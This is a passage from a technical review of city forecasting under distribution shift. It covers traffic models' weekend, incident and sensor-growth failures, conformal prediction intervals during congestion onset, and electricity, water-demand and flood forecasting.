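The proof requires the change to affect both the history and the outcome, so it does not cover a case where traffic halves just after the window ends. It also does not cover a change in the order of readings. The lists 100, 120, 140 and 140, 120, 100 have a Wasserstein distance of zero, although traffic rises in the first and falls in the second. A Saturday that peaks at noon instead of 8:00 has changed in order, and calculating the distance on normalized windows does not reveal it. Bishi and colleagues also tried normalized windows, without success.

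### What repaired the San Diego weekends

The table shows weekend MAE on LargeST-SD, in vehicles per 15 minutes, for the main remedies that Bishi and colleagues tried and for the unchanged foundation models.

| Approach | Weekend MAE |
|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, standard training including weekends | **16.21** |
| Model chosen by timestamp | 21.57 |
| TimesFM, unchanged | 23.82 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays only | 24.67 |
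| Chronos-2, unchanged | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 with test-time adaptation | 27.80 |
| Graph WaveNet, weekdays only, with per-window normalization | 27.85 |

Weekend error was low only when the training data included weekends. To rule out the amount of data as the reason, the researchers trained Graph WaveNet on two samples of the same size. The weekend error was 15.35 with the sample that included weekends and 29.27 with the sample that had only weekdays. A city with limited storage or computing time should therefore keep a few examples of every traffic pattern rather than many of the most common one.

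Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use. The version in the audit added a small set of weights to Chronos-2 and updated them on each input window, without using actual future readings. It reduced the model's training loss by 13% on weekdays but increased it by 8% at weekends. The adapter's starting values came from weekday data, which may be why the adjustments moved weekend forecasts in the wrong direction. Shorter histories did not help either. Chronos-2's weekend error was 26.80 with 48 hours of readings and 29.76 with 24 hours. The listed remedies do not include a history longer than a week, which would contain the previous Saturday, although Chronos-2 accepts one.

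Choosing a model by timestamp worked because the day of the week is known in advance. The rule used whichever of the historical average, Chronos-2 and TimesFM had done best on earlier validation data, which was Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. Over the whole test period, its MAE was 20.46, against 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone and 18.50 for the trained Graph WaveNet. This is an easy improvement for a city that cannot train its own network. Public holidays are harder, because a rule based only on the day of the week treats a holiday Monday as an ordinary one. The rule would need a holiday calendar, and a city has few past holidays on which to compare models.

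The normalization that protects foundation models from changes in level did not transfer well to Graph WaveNet. It narrowed the gap between weekday and weekend errors from 43% to 26%, but it raised the weekend error. Hu, Gauthier and Naima (2026), in *Reversible Residual Normalization Alleviates Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift*, found a similar problem over a longer period. They trained DCRNN on San Diego counts from 2019 and tested it on three months of 2021. Standard reversible normalization raised the MAE of its three-hour-ahead forecasts from 48.70 to 58.07 vehicles. Rescaling every sensor separately puts a busy interchange and a quiet suburban road on the same scale, which removes information that a graph-based model needs.

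Their own version limits how strongly each sensor is rescaled and includes the road graph in the transformation. It cut DCRNN's error by 5%, to 46.26, and Graph WaveNet's by 15%, from 43.35 to 36.69. On METR-LA, where the test period directly follows the training period, the improvement was only about 1% at the longest horizon.

### Incidents and closures

Normalization cannot help with a crash that happens after the input window ends. Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Spectrally-Regularized Graph Network with Disruption-Aware Training…*, matched PEMS-BAY with 3,876 incident reports from the California Highway Patrol. They kept the 996 incidents in which flow fell at least 30% below its usual level, then removed apparent sensor failures, which left 852. The models forecast the next half hour using only readings from before the incident.

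For the seven models that were accurate in normal traffic, the root mean squared error was 116% to 149% higher during incidents than on the standard test. DCRNN's error rose by 120%, Graph WaveNet's by 122% and STAEformer's by 149%. Part of this increase is unavoidable, since sensor readings cannot predict most crashes. Some of it may also reflect busier hours, because the standard test covers the whole test period, including quiet nights. A more worrying result for a traffic control centre is that Graph WaveNet did no better when its input included the start of the incident. Its error on this slightly larger set of 990 incidents was 0.688 in the study's normalized units, compared with 0.666 when the input contained no sign of the incident.

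Nguyen and Le also tried to prepare their own model by adding artificial incidents to its training data. They picked a tenth of the sensors at random and cut the later half of each sensor's input readings by 20% to 70%. Removing this step left the error unchanged at 0.703, and a model without any of the special components had a lower error of 0.677. The artificial incidents may not have helped because the readings that the network had to forecast stayed normal. This rewarded the network for ignoring a sudden drop, whereas a real incident changes the traffic that follows.

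Road closures are harder to study because each one changes the network differently and few datasets record them. Wang, Difallah and colleagues (2026) disconnected roads in a traffic simulator and report in *UniST-Pred* that their model kept its accuracy. How far this applies to real closures depends on whether real drivers choose new routes as the simulated ones do.

### New sensors and slow growth

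Sensor networks grow while models are in use. *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) organizes detector records from nine California districts into yearly lists of sensors, covering up to 27 years. It extends *XXLTraffic* (2024), the same team's collection of long-term traffic records. In the largest comparison, on district 4, the list grew from 1,266 sensors in 2002 to 4,110 in 2025.

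For each year, they took 31 days of readings and used the first 60% for training, the next 20% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. The models forecast the next hour. The table gives the MAE in vehicles per five minutes, averaged over all the test years.

| Method | District 4, 2002–2025 | District 5, 2005–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first year only | 42.1 | 27.4 |
| Last reading repeated | 27.7 | 15.3 |
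| Updated yearly on new sensors only | 23.7 | 14.0 |
| Trained from scratch every year | 22.1 | 11.9 |
| Updated yearly on all sensors | 21.4 | 11.5 |

A model that nobody updated ended up far less accurate than a forecast that repeats the last reading. Some of that gap in district 4 may come from a poor start, since only 16% of the possible test values from 2002 were usable, but the same thing happened in district 5. Continuing to train last year's model, called fine-tuning, beat retraining from scratch in all nine districts and in every repeated run. From 2018 to 2025 the advantage was 3% to 5%. Fine-tuning was also faster, taking 46 minutes for the whole district 4 sequence compared with 104 minutes for retraining.

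Of the seven methods that Yin and colleagues ran in all nine districts, updating on the new sensors alone gave the lowest error for those sensors in six districts. However, its error across the whole network was higher than that of full fine-tuning in every district. Including new sensors in the training data made little difference to the forecasts for old ones, less than 1% in two districts where the researchers tested this directly. Location records matter more. The error on new sensors in district 4 rose by 11% when sensors without a position recorded by that date had no links to their neighbours. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the test used only four of the available location files and so cut off more sensors than necessary.

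These results support updating a model at least once a year, but they do not show how quickly its accuracy declines between updates. The test days in each year come soon after the training days, so the study never tests a model that is, say, six months old.

### The break of 2020

In *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on one year of city data and tested them on the same dates in that year and the next. Four of their six datasets run from 2019 to 2020, so the second test falls in the pandemic. The other two cover ordinary years. The table compares STID, a small network with a learned embedding for each sensor, with the same network without those embeddings. The numbers are mean absolute errors (MAE) in each dataset's own units.

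| Dataset and years | STID, same year | STID, next year | No embeddings, same year | No embeddings, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York traffic speeds, 2019–2020 | 4.65 | 6.19 | 5.26 | 4.47 |
| New York 311 requests, 2019–2020 | 2.09 | 2.61 | 2.19 | 2.69 |
| Zurich pedestrians, 2019–2020 | 27.85 | 38.54 | 33.36 | 36.39 |
| Chicago shared bicycles, 2019–2020 | 1.30 | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| California traffic flow, 2016–2017 | 14.27 | 36.76 | 16.07 | 16.23 |
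| Chicago taxis, 2013–2014 | 13.73 | 19.74 | 16.47 | 22.22 |

In the pandemic datasets, STID's error rose by between 25% for 311 requests (New York's non-emergency service calls) and 47% for bicycles. The error also rose by 44% for taxis between two ordinary years, and by 158% for California traffic flow. The study has no 2018–2019 comparison for the same services, so it cannot separate the effect of the lockdowns from the usual loss of accuracy over a year.

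The pandemic affected services in different ways. In Zurich, the daily rhythm of pedestrian traffic stayed fairly stable, but differences between places grew, probably because more people worked from home. In New York, the pattern of 311 requests across districts barely changed, but the number of requests changed over time.

Sensor embeddings improved forecasts in the training year but often worsened them afterwards. Without them, the network forecast New York speeds better in May 2020 than in May 2019, and its error on California flow barely rose. A loss of accuracy as large as STID's on the California data is hard to explain by drivers' behaviour alone. Individual detectors may have recorded something different the next year, which would make a learned description of each detector misleading. Training the embeddings with dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training,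 cut STID's root mean squared error on next year's California flow from 54 to 24, but raised its error in the training year by about 3 points.

Methods designed specifically for distribution shift similarly gave up accuracy in the training year for better results on some datasets the next year. One of them, STONE, was worse than STID on all six datasets in the training year but better on four of them in the next, including 311 requests (2.20 against 2.61) and taxis (17.62 against 19.74). On the other two, Zurich pedestrians and Chicago bicycles, it was still much worse (49.22 against 38.54, and 3.06 against 1.91). *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (2024), which extends the New York speed test to 2022, also reports that STONE and two related methods are much less accurate than ordinary models on data from the training period. A city would therefore need to know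 that conditions were about to change for such a method to be worth using.

### Moving to another city

Models with embeddings for individual sensors must be retrained for another city, but models that use general features can work there without retraining, though less well. Shahin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), in *Speaking the Same Traffic Language*, predicted traffic incidents in Florida and in Tallinn, Estonia. They converted the data from both places to a common format and trained three kinds of model. Accuracy reached 94% when a model was tested in the place where it was trained. Using a model in the other place without retraining lowered its F1 score by 13% to 15%. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of incidents that the model finds. It is more informative than accuracy here because a model that never predicts an incident can be highly accurate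 if incidents are rare.

Features based on deviations from normal speed and unusual travel times transferred, but traffic volumes and time-of-day patterns did not. This fits the normalization result above, because a road's deviation from its usual state means much the same in both places, whereas 800 cars an hour may be heavy traffic on one road and light on another. The study covers only one pair of places, and their data standards differ, so some of the loss may come from how the agencies define and record incidents rather than from differences in traffic.

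### Smaller and more frequent updates

Yearly fine-tuning changes the whole model, but several newer methods leave the trained network alone and adjust something small around it. *Learning with Calibration* (Chen and Liang, 2025) corrects the forecasts after the network has produced them. Its method, ST-TTC, splits each 12-step forecast into waves of different lengths and slightly changes the height and timing of the waves for each sensor. This suits peaks that have become higher or moved later. When all the true readings for an old forecast have arrived, ST-TTC uses them for one small update.

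The gains from ST-TTC on ordinary traffic data were mostly below 2% for six networks on four California datasets. They were larger when the network had little training data or the shift was strong. On an energy dataset with abrupt changes, ST-TTC reduced the error of one continually updated model by 33%. In the California tests by Yin and colleagues, adding it to a model retrained every year reduced the mean absolute error by an average of at most 0.16 vehicles in any comparison, so it is better as a supplement to retraining than as a replacement.

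*Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleST, which instead keeps the forecaster fixed and changes its input. A small network, with under 2% as many parameters as the full model, learns from recent data how to adjust the readings before they reach the forecaster. With two weeks of data, SimpleST improved accuracy by 3% to 6% on average across five California datasets and ran 2 to 46 times faster than other ways of adapting the model. With one of the base networks, it did better than ordinary fine-tuning on four datasets and worse on the fifth. None of the datasets covers more than six months, so the results apply to gradual changes over weeks.

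Retrieval methods search past records for situations like the present one and base the forecast on what happened next, without new training. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Memory*, describe two ways this can fail. After a severe shift, even the closest match may be poor, and two similar mornings may be followed by very different afternoons. Their system, REMIND, therefore relies less on memory when the matches are weak or their outcomes disagree. On a California traffic dataset, its mean absolute error was 16.63, 7% lower than the 17.91 of the best of eight other probabilistic forecasters. They compared it with other methods for handling shift only on hydrological data, where it led its closest rival by about 1%, so whether it would beat simple retraining on traffic is unknown.

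How often a model adapts may matter as much as the method. *More Sensors Only One Field* (2026) gives 12-step mean absolute errors of 18.9 to 21.8 on California data for six methods that update between periods. Two methods that keep adjusting during use, ST-TTC and DOL, had lower errors of 17.4 and 13.9. These results depend on when each method receives the true readings. Chen and Liang warn that immediate updates can leak information, because a forecast for the next hour cannot be scored until that hour has passed. A city should check that a test accounted for this delay before accepting a large gain from continuous updating.

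A simple schedule may be enough to decide when to fully retrain a model. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tests a system that uses forecast errors to make that decision. On a traffic benchmark, the system retrained 17 times and reduced the mean squared error by 21% compared with never retraining, while retraining 17 times at even intervals reduced it by 23%. Across all the study's benchmarks, the system ranked only slightly better than the schedule.

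## Prediction intervals and the onset of congestion

Keeping a model up to date lowers its average error, but an operator also needs to know how far off a particular forecast could be. A forecast of 55 mph calls for one response if the speed will almost certainly stay between 50 and 60 mph, and for another if it could fall to 15. Forecasters express this uncertainty with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the interval. It can match the stated share on average and still be poor in the minutes when congestion begins, which is when operators most need the forecast.

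### Quantiles and the pinball loss

Some forecasters, including Chronos-2, predict quantiles. The outcome should be below the 5% quantile 5% of the time and below the 95% quantile 95% of the time, so the two together make a 90% interval. A network learns a quantile if its training minimises the pinball loss. For a probability p, a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss is

p × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − p) × (q − y) otherwise.

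With p = 0.95, the loss is 9.5 when the outcome is ten cars above the forecast q and only 0.5 when it is ten cars below. Raising q by one car lowers the loss by 0.95 each time the outcome is higher than q and raises it by 0.05 each time it is lower. These effects balance when 5% of outcomes are higher, so the best q is the 95% quantile. With p = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, so a model trained to minimise the MAE learns the median.

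Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that developers can add quantiles to almost any forecaster by changing its loss function. The learned quantiles may still be wrong on new data, and the loss does not guarantee their coverage.

### Conformal calibration with 19 past errors

Conformal calibration sets the width of an interval from errors the model has already made. For a 90% interval it has four steps:

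1. Run the model on n past cases that it did not train on.
2. Record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that error to each new forecast and subtract it, which gives the two ends of the interval.

Suppose the 19 most recent errors, in mph, are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3, 3.8, 4.5, 6.0 and 14.0. A 90% interval uses the error at position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18 in this list, which is 6.0. A forecast of 58 mph therefore gets an interval from 52 to 64 mph.

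The method works if the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when sorted with the other 19. It then has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than 6.0 mph. The size of the largest error doesn't affect the interval, which would be the same if the 14 mph miss had been 40 mph.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the past and future cases would not change their joint probability. Under this condition, the coverage of a 90% interval is at least 90% and, if no two errors are equal, at most 90% + 1/(n + 1). These bounds hold for any model, but a poor model gets wide intervals.

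The 90% coverage is also an average over the possible sets of past errors. With only 19 errors, about one set in twelve gives an interval that covers less than 80% of future cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 errors, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

Traffic data violate the exchangeability condition because errors five minutes apart tend to be similar and travel patterns change between the calibration period and later use. Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Non-Exchangeability for Conformal Prediction in Graph-Structured Multivariate Time Series*, add that the readings of the whole network might not be exchangeable even if each sensor's were, because traffic at one sensor affects its neighbours.

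### What average coverage can hide

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe two groups that make up 90% and 10% of cases. If the intervals always contain the true value in the first group and never in the second, overall coverage is exactly 90%. On a road, the second group could be the times when traffic is breaking down.

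No method can fully close this gap without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) proves that a method guaranteeing coverage for every individual input would need intervals of infinite average length at almost every point of a continuous range of inputs. A method can achieve coverage within large groups by calibrating each group on its own past errors. But the software must know the group when it makes the forecast, which is easy for weekends and districts and much harder for a breakdown that has not happened yet.

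Coverage can differ widely between districts. *CONTINA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) forecasts hourly taxi and bicycle demand in New York and Chicago with 90% intervals. For New York taxis in April 2019, intervals from plain conformal calibration contained 89.8% of outcomes across the city but only 71.9% in the district with the lowest coverage.

### Errors when traffic changes state

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, measured errors and coverage separately for each traffic regime (a recognisable operating condition). They tested Moirai and two earlier relatives of Chronos-2, Chronos-T5 and Chronos-Bolt, zero-shot on METR-LA and PEMS-BAY. They drew three random sets of 30 sensors from the 50 most often congested in each dataset.

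They sorted each case by the speeds that followed the forecast. A case counted as free flow if every reading was above 55 mph, as congestion if every reading was below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise. The transition group therefore also includes roads that stay at 40 mph for the whole period. Other thresholds are possible, and *MTP* (2025), a study that classifies METR-LA readings, uses 60 and 40 mph.

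On PEMS-BAY, the three models had an overall MAE of 3.0 to 3.1 mph an hour ahead, but 11.0 to 11.3 mph in transitions. The overall average can be low despite such large errors when the difficult cases are rare. For example, if 90% of forecasts miss by 2 mph and 10% miss by 11 mph, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.9 mph. Similarly, if 90% of forecasts are for steady traffic and 10% are for transitions, intervals that contain 94% of outcomes in steady traffic and 55% in transitions have an overall coverage of 90.1%.

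Chronos-Bolt's actual coverage in PEMS-BAY transitions was 54.9%, the lowest of the three models. Moirai's was the highest, at 71.6%, perhaps because it had trained on PEMS-BAY. In METR-LA transitions, the three models' coverage ranged from 68% to 80%.

Part of the shortfall comes from sorting cases by their outcome, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose traffic keeps flowing on 92 of 100 similar mornings and breaks down on the other eight. A correct 90% interval can leave out all eight breakdowns. Even a perfect forecaster's intervals might therefore cover fewer than 90% of transitions.

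A simple lookup gives an idea of what coverage is achievable. For each sensor, it uses the speeds that followed similar current speeds in the training data as the forecast distribution. It covered about 82% of transitions on both datasets, so most of the gap on PEMS-BAY comes from the models.

The short input history may also have contributed. The models received 14 hours of readings, so the input for a forecast made at 6:45 in the morning began at 16:45 the day before and included no earlier morning rush. Wang and colleagues also forecast each sensor separately, although slow traffic at a sensor further down the road can signal a coming breakdown.

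### Two likely speeds and an interval between them

Suppose traffic on a four-mile stretch of highway is moving at 55 mph just before the morning rush. If the speed holds, the drive takes a little over four minutes. If a bottleneck ahead fills up and the speed drops to 15 mph, it takes 16. Speeds in between occur mostly during the short transition from one state to the other.

The distribution of future speeds has two peaks. At individual sensors that are often congested, Wang and colleagues found one peak near 18 mph and another near 65 mph, with few readings between 30 and 40 mph. Data from all sensors together seem to have only one peak, near 60 to 65 mph, because most readings come from free-flowing traffic.

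The foundation models produced intervals with a single peak, centred at roughly 30 to 45 mph. If traffic has a 60% chance of moving at 60 mph and a 40% chance of moving at 15 mph, the average is 42 mph, a speed that will almost never occur. An interval from 30 to 54 mph around that average would miss both likely speeds.

### Why adaptive conformal inference helps little

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the width of the intervals while the forecaster is in use. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for data that change over time. For a target of 10% misses, the rule is

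a(t+1) = a(t) + γ × (0.1 − miss(t)).

Here a(t) is the miss rate that the software currently allows for, and the interval's half-width is the 1 − a(t) quantile of past errors. miss(t) is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. γ is a step size, which Gibbs and Candès set at 0.005. Each miss lowers a(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises a(t) by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

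The rule keeps the long-run share of misses close to 10% without any assumptions about the data. With these settings, the share of misses after T forecasts differs from 10% by at most 181/T. For a forecaster that runs every five minutes, this limit falls to one percentage point after about 63 days. In tests on share prices, coverage stayed near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while intervals without the adjustment failed.

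The guarantee covers only the number of misses, not their timing, so they can all fall in transitions. The rule also reacts slowly. Twelve misses in a row, an hour of five-minute forecasts, lower a(t) only from 0.100 to 0.046, so the interval uses the 95.4% quantile of past errors instead of the 90% quantile. Hits in the quiet hours that follow then narrow the interval again. For a forecast an hour ahead, the first miss is known only after that hour has passed.

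Wang and colleagues found that the adaptive rule raised the foundation models' coverage during transitions by 0.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Using a separate a(t) for each regime raised it by a similar amount, 1.3 to 2.9 points. They conclude that changing an interval's width cannot correct its shape. An interval from 10 to 70 mph would cover nearly every outcome but would be too wide for an operator to act on.

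### Adding past outcomes to the forecast

Wang and colleagues' own correction changes the shape of the distribution. Their software uses the training data to estimate how likely the road is to change regime, given the sensor and its current speed. It then replaces some of the model's 100 sample forecasts with speeds that followed similar readings in the past. The number it replaces depends on the chance of a change and a weight between 0.1 and 0.5. With a weight of 0.5 and a 40% chance of a change, for example, it would replace 20 samples. In steady free flow it replaces almost none.

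The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals in transitions, one hour ahead.

| Dataset and model | Unchanged | Adaptive rule | Mixture | Mixture and adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA, Chronos-T5 | 68.2% | 71.3% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| METR-LA, Chronos-Bolt | 68.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| METR-LA, Moirai | 80.3% | 80.9% | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| PEMS-BAY, Chronos-T5 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
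| PEMS-BAY, Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| PEMS-BAY, Moirai | 71.6% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 74.9% |

The mixture alone raised coverage by 2.6 to 16.3 percentage points, with the largest gain for the model that had the lowest coverage to begin with. It also made the intervals about 50% to 80% wider. Wang and colleagues did not compare this with widening the original intervals by the same amount, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the better shape rather than the extra width.

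On PEMS-BAY, the simple lookup had an overall MAE of 3.11 mph, about the same as the models', and its 81.7% coverage in transitions was higher than that of any corrected model. On METR-LA, however, its overall MAE was 12.90 mph, more than twice theirs. A city could run this comparison on its own sensors before paying for a foundation model.

### Models trained to predict a distribution

Instead of correcting a finished forecast, Xiong, Fonod and Geroliminis (2026), in *Unveiling Stochasticity*, replaced the last layer of existing traffic networks, including Graph WaveNet and STAEformer. The new layer predicts a weighted sum of five bell curves:

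p(x) = Σₖ πₖ × N(x; μₖ, σₖ²).

Each curve has a mean μ, a variance σ² and a weight π, and the weights add up to 1. To form a 90% interval, the software adds speeds, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches 90%. The interval can have separate parts, such as 11 to 21 mph and 56 to 68 mph. These two parts cover 22 mph in total, whereas one continuous range containing both would cover 57 mph.

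On METR-LA, this layer made STAEformer's intervals 22% narrower on average than those of a version with a single bell curve. Their coverage was also closer to the stated level, missing it by an average of 1 percentage point instead of 5. On PEMS-BAY the intervals were again 22% narrower, but their coverage missed the stated level by an average of 11 points instead of 4.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that Bay Area traffic is closer to a single bell curve. This is compatible with the two peaks that Wang and colleagues found there, because Wang's group chose the most congested sensors and Xiong's group used the whole network. Xiong and colleagues did not report coverage by regime, so the effect on transitions is unknown. In one example from a simulation of Barcelona, congestion began to build at minute 75. The new layer's forecast showed a congested peak by minute 78, while the ordinary forecast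 reacted slowly.

Lv and colleagues' system, REMIND, combines two forecasts, one based on similar past cases and the other mainly on current readings. The predicted distribution widens as the gap between the forecasts grows. If the forecasts have equal weight and are 60 and 15 mph, the gap alone gives a standard deviation of 22.5 mph. On Californian traffic data, REMIND's predicted distributions scored only 1.6% better than those of the best competing model on a measure that combines accuracy and uncertainty, compared with a 7% advantage in mean absolute error.

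*Spatiotemporal Forecasting of Incidents and Congestion with Implications for Sustainable Traffic Control* (2025) describes a model that learns intervals directly and gives extra weight to sudden spikes in congestion during training. The method then widens the interval for each road link according to errors on held-out data.

Other methods improve the calibration step. CONTINA, Yang and colleagues' method, starts from learned quantiles and runs the adaptive rule separately for each district, giving each its own step size. For New York taxis in April 2019, it raised coverage in the worst district from 71.9% to 89.4%, and citywide coverage was 89.9%.

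Guo and colleagues separate a network's recent errors into a part that many sensors share and a local part, and use both to set each interval. On METR-LA, with forecasts five minutes ahead, their 95% intervals averaged 11.7 mph wide with 94.4% coverage, compared with 13.6 mph and 94.7% for plain conformal calibration. These figures average over all traffic conditions, so the narrower intervals could still miss the true speed more often during transitions.

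## Forecasting electricity, water, floods and emergency calls

Most traffic forecasts cover the next hour, but other city services have to decide earlier. Grid operators choose which power stations will run a day or more in advance. Water utilities schedule their pumps for the next 24 hours, flood warnings help only if people have time to act on them, and ambulance services place vehicles before calls come in. In each of these services, an error in one direction usually does much more harm than an error in the other, so the most accurate single forecast is often the wrong number to plan for.

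### Electricity demand a day ahead

Electricity forecasts cover whole regions because cities share a grid. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, uses weather forecasts and the calendar to forecast load (total demand for power) for each of the next 168 hours. It also runs the same model on the weather that actually occurred and calls the result a backcast. Any error in the backcast comes from the model rather than the weather forecast.

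PJM, which operates the grid from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast, publishes its average forecasting error every month. In July 2026 the error was 1.60% over all hours and 1.77% in peak hours (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*), compared with 1.73% and 1.87% in January (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*).

January's average looks ordinary even though the month included a severe winter storm. According to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), the forecast on 22 January was for a peak of 147,347 MW at 8:00 on the 27th. The highest load between 23 January and 2 February was 140,049 MW, so the forecast was at least 5% too high. Temperatures on the 27th were 6°F warmer than forecast. Operators could not wait for a better forecast because they had to commit gas-fired plants by 9:00 on Friday 23 January for the whole period from Saturday to Tuesday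 morning.

School closures added to the error. PJM must publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., shortly before the next morning's peak between 7 and 9 a.m. PJM also has no common source of closure data and finds it hard to convert closures into megawatts. A closure is a concept shift, since the same temperature goes with a different load. The 2020 lockdowns caused the same kind of shift on a far larger scale, and for weeks instead of a morning.

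Smoke caused a similar problem in summer. Dajewski (2026), in *July Hot Weather Operations*, reports that smoke from wildfires in Minnesota and Canada kept mid-July temperatures 2 to 7 degrees below the day-ahead forecast, which lowered load. A more accurate load model would have helped little because its weather input was wrong.

Foundation models can also forecast electricity load, but some public tests use data that appears in training sets. *$t_0$* (2026), which presents a new foundation model, tests it on electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. A corpus used to train many public models contains that series twice. The real series in the corpus all end before 2022, so the developers repeated the test on demand from 2024.

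### Data centres that may or may not arrive

Weather and calendar data are of little help in predicting how much electricity data centres will use next year. PJM adds data centres to its long-term forecast separately, using figures from local utilities. Boyd (2026), in *Data Center Accuracy Report*, lists how quickly sites increase their use as one source of uncertainty. PJM (2026) compared its 2025 forecast with the actual peak in July 2025. The table shows the zones that have both figures, in megawatts.

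| Zone | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 |
| Commonwealth Edison (Chicago) | 546 | 623 |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 |
| **Total** | **7,566** | **8,167** |

The forecast total was 7% too low, and nearly all of the shortfall came from Dominion, where the forecast was 11% below the actual load. Some of this load may belong to large customers other than data centres.

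In Texas the concern is that the forecast is too high. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives a preliminary forecast of 278,003 MW for 2029 and 367,790 MW for 2032. Peak demand in May 2026 was 77,822 MW. The forecast relies on what transmission and distribution companies report about their customers' plans, and ERCOT said it expected growth to be lower. One reason such totals grow too large is that the same project can appear in the queues of several grids, as *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains.

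ERCOT proposed two ways to correct the forecast. The first would scale it down according to the share of earlier computing projects that connected to the grid on schedule. The second would count only projects that meet the criteria of a new joint study, Batch Zero. According to ERCOT (2026), customers had requested more than 450 GW, of which roughly 100 GW was likely to qualify. On 18 June 2026 the Texas regulator chose the Batch Zero option, which had been through extensive public comment.

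The rejected correction had the advantage of being based on what earlier projects did. Even a project with final approval may use much less power than planned. Large loads with approval to switch on totaled 9,456 MW, but ERCOT (2026) observed peak use of 4,370 MW, or 46%, in July 2026. The 4,370 MW is the sum of each site's own highest reading, so the sites together probably never used that much at one time. Some sites may still have been increasing their use.

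### Water: a competition that a simple average nearly won

Water utilities forecast demand to schedule pumps and valves. *Battle of Water Demand Forecasting* (Alvisi, Franchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 31 teams forecast inflow to ten districts of a network in north-east Italy. The teams received weather data, calendar data and hourly inflow records going back to January 2021. They had to forecast four separate weeks between July 2022 and March 2023, hour by hour. Inflow includes leaks, so it is not exactly the amount people use.

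The organisers scored the average error on the first day, the average error on the other six days, and the largest single error on the first day. In most districts the average errors were below 10% of the mean inflow. The largest error averaged more than 20% in almost every district and exceeded 100% for some teams. Districts with higher inflow were easier to forecast, probably because differences between individual users average out.

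The organisers also scored a baseline that forecast each hour of the week as the mean of that hour over the previous four weeks. It would have come 12th, ahead of 20 of the 31 teams, nearly all of which used machine learning. The winning team combined more than 50 models and adjusted their weights according to past performance. Most of the methods that beat the baseline either contained a similar simple method or used one as a check. Even the winner ranked near the bottom on at least one combination of district, week and score.

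Water demand forecasts were worst in two countryside districts during the last week of July 2022. Many houses there have pools and large gardens that need watering, so demand falls sharply when it rains in summer. Most teams overestimated demand. The organisers had given them the weather that actually occurred that week, so the errors arose because their models had not captured how rain changes demand in those districts. In daily use, an uncertain rain forecast would add to the error.

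A water model can also look more useful than it is when it is tested with readings the utility wouldn't have in time. *A Novel Deep Neural Network Architecture for Real-Time Water Demand Forecasting* (2025) forecasts demand in two districts at 15-minute intervals, under two scenarios. In the first, the model always has the latest true reading. In the second, it forecasts 96 steps, a full day, and feeds each forecast back as input. The second is the realistic one because the utility's database updates only at the end of each day. A utility should ask which scenario a supplier's accuracy figure describes.

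### Flood warnings without flood gauges

Google forecasts river floods with models trained on gauge records. *AIFL* (2026) presents a competing model and compares it with Google's published forecasts for 1,218 river stations from 2021 to 2024. Google's model had a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.624 and AIFL 0.518, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's mean flow. On a second score, which combines correlation with errors in the average and variability of the flow, the medians were closer, at 0.678 for Google and 0.636 for AIFL. AIFL did better at 43% of the stations, so a city should compare both on its own river. These scores cover daily flow in general and do not measure how many floods a warning system would catch.

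Flash floods in cities need another method, because heavy rain can flood a street far from any gauge. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes the model that Google released in March 2026. Google's language model Gemini first extracted the places and dates of past floods from news reports. A recurrent network then learned to connect those floods with weather data and fixed features such as building density, terrain and how well the soil absorbs water. It predicts whether a flash flood is likely in the next 24 hours in a given square of 20 by 20 kilometres. Residents and authorities can see the forecasts on Google's Flood Hub website.

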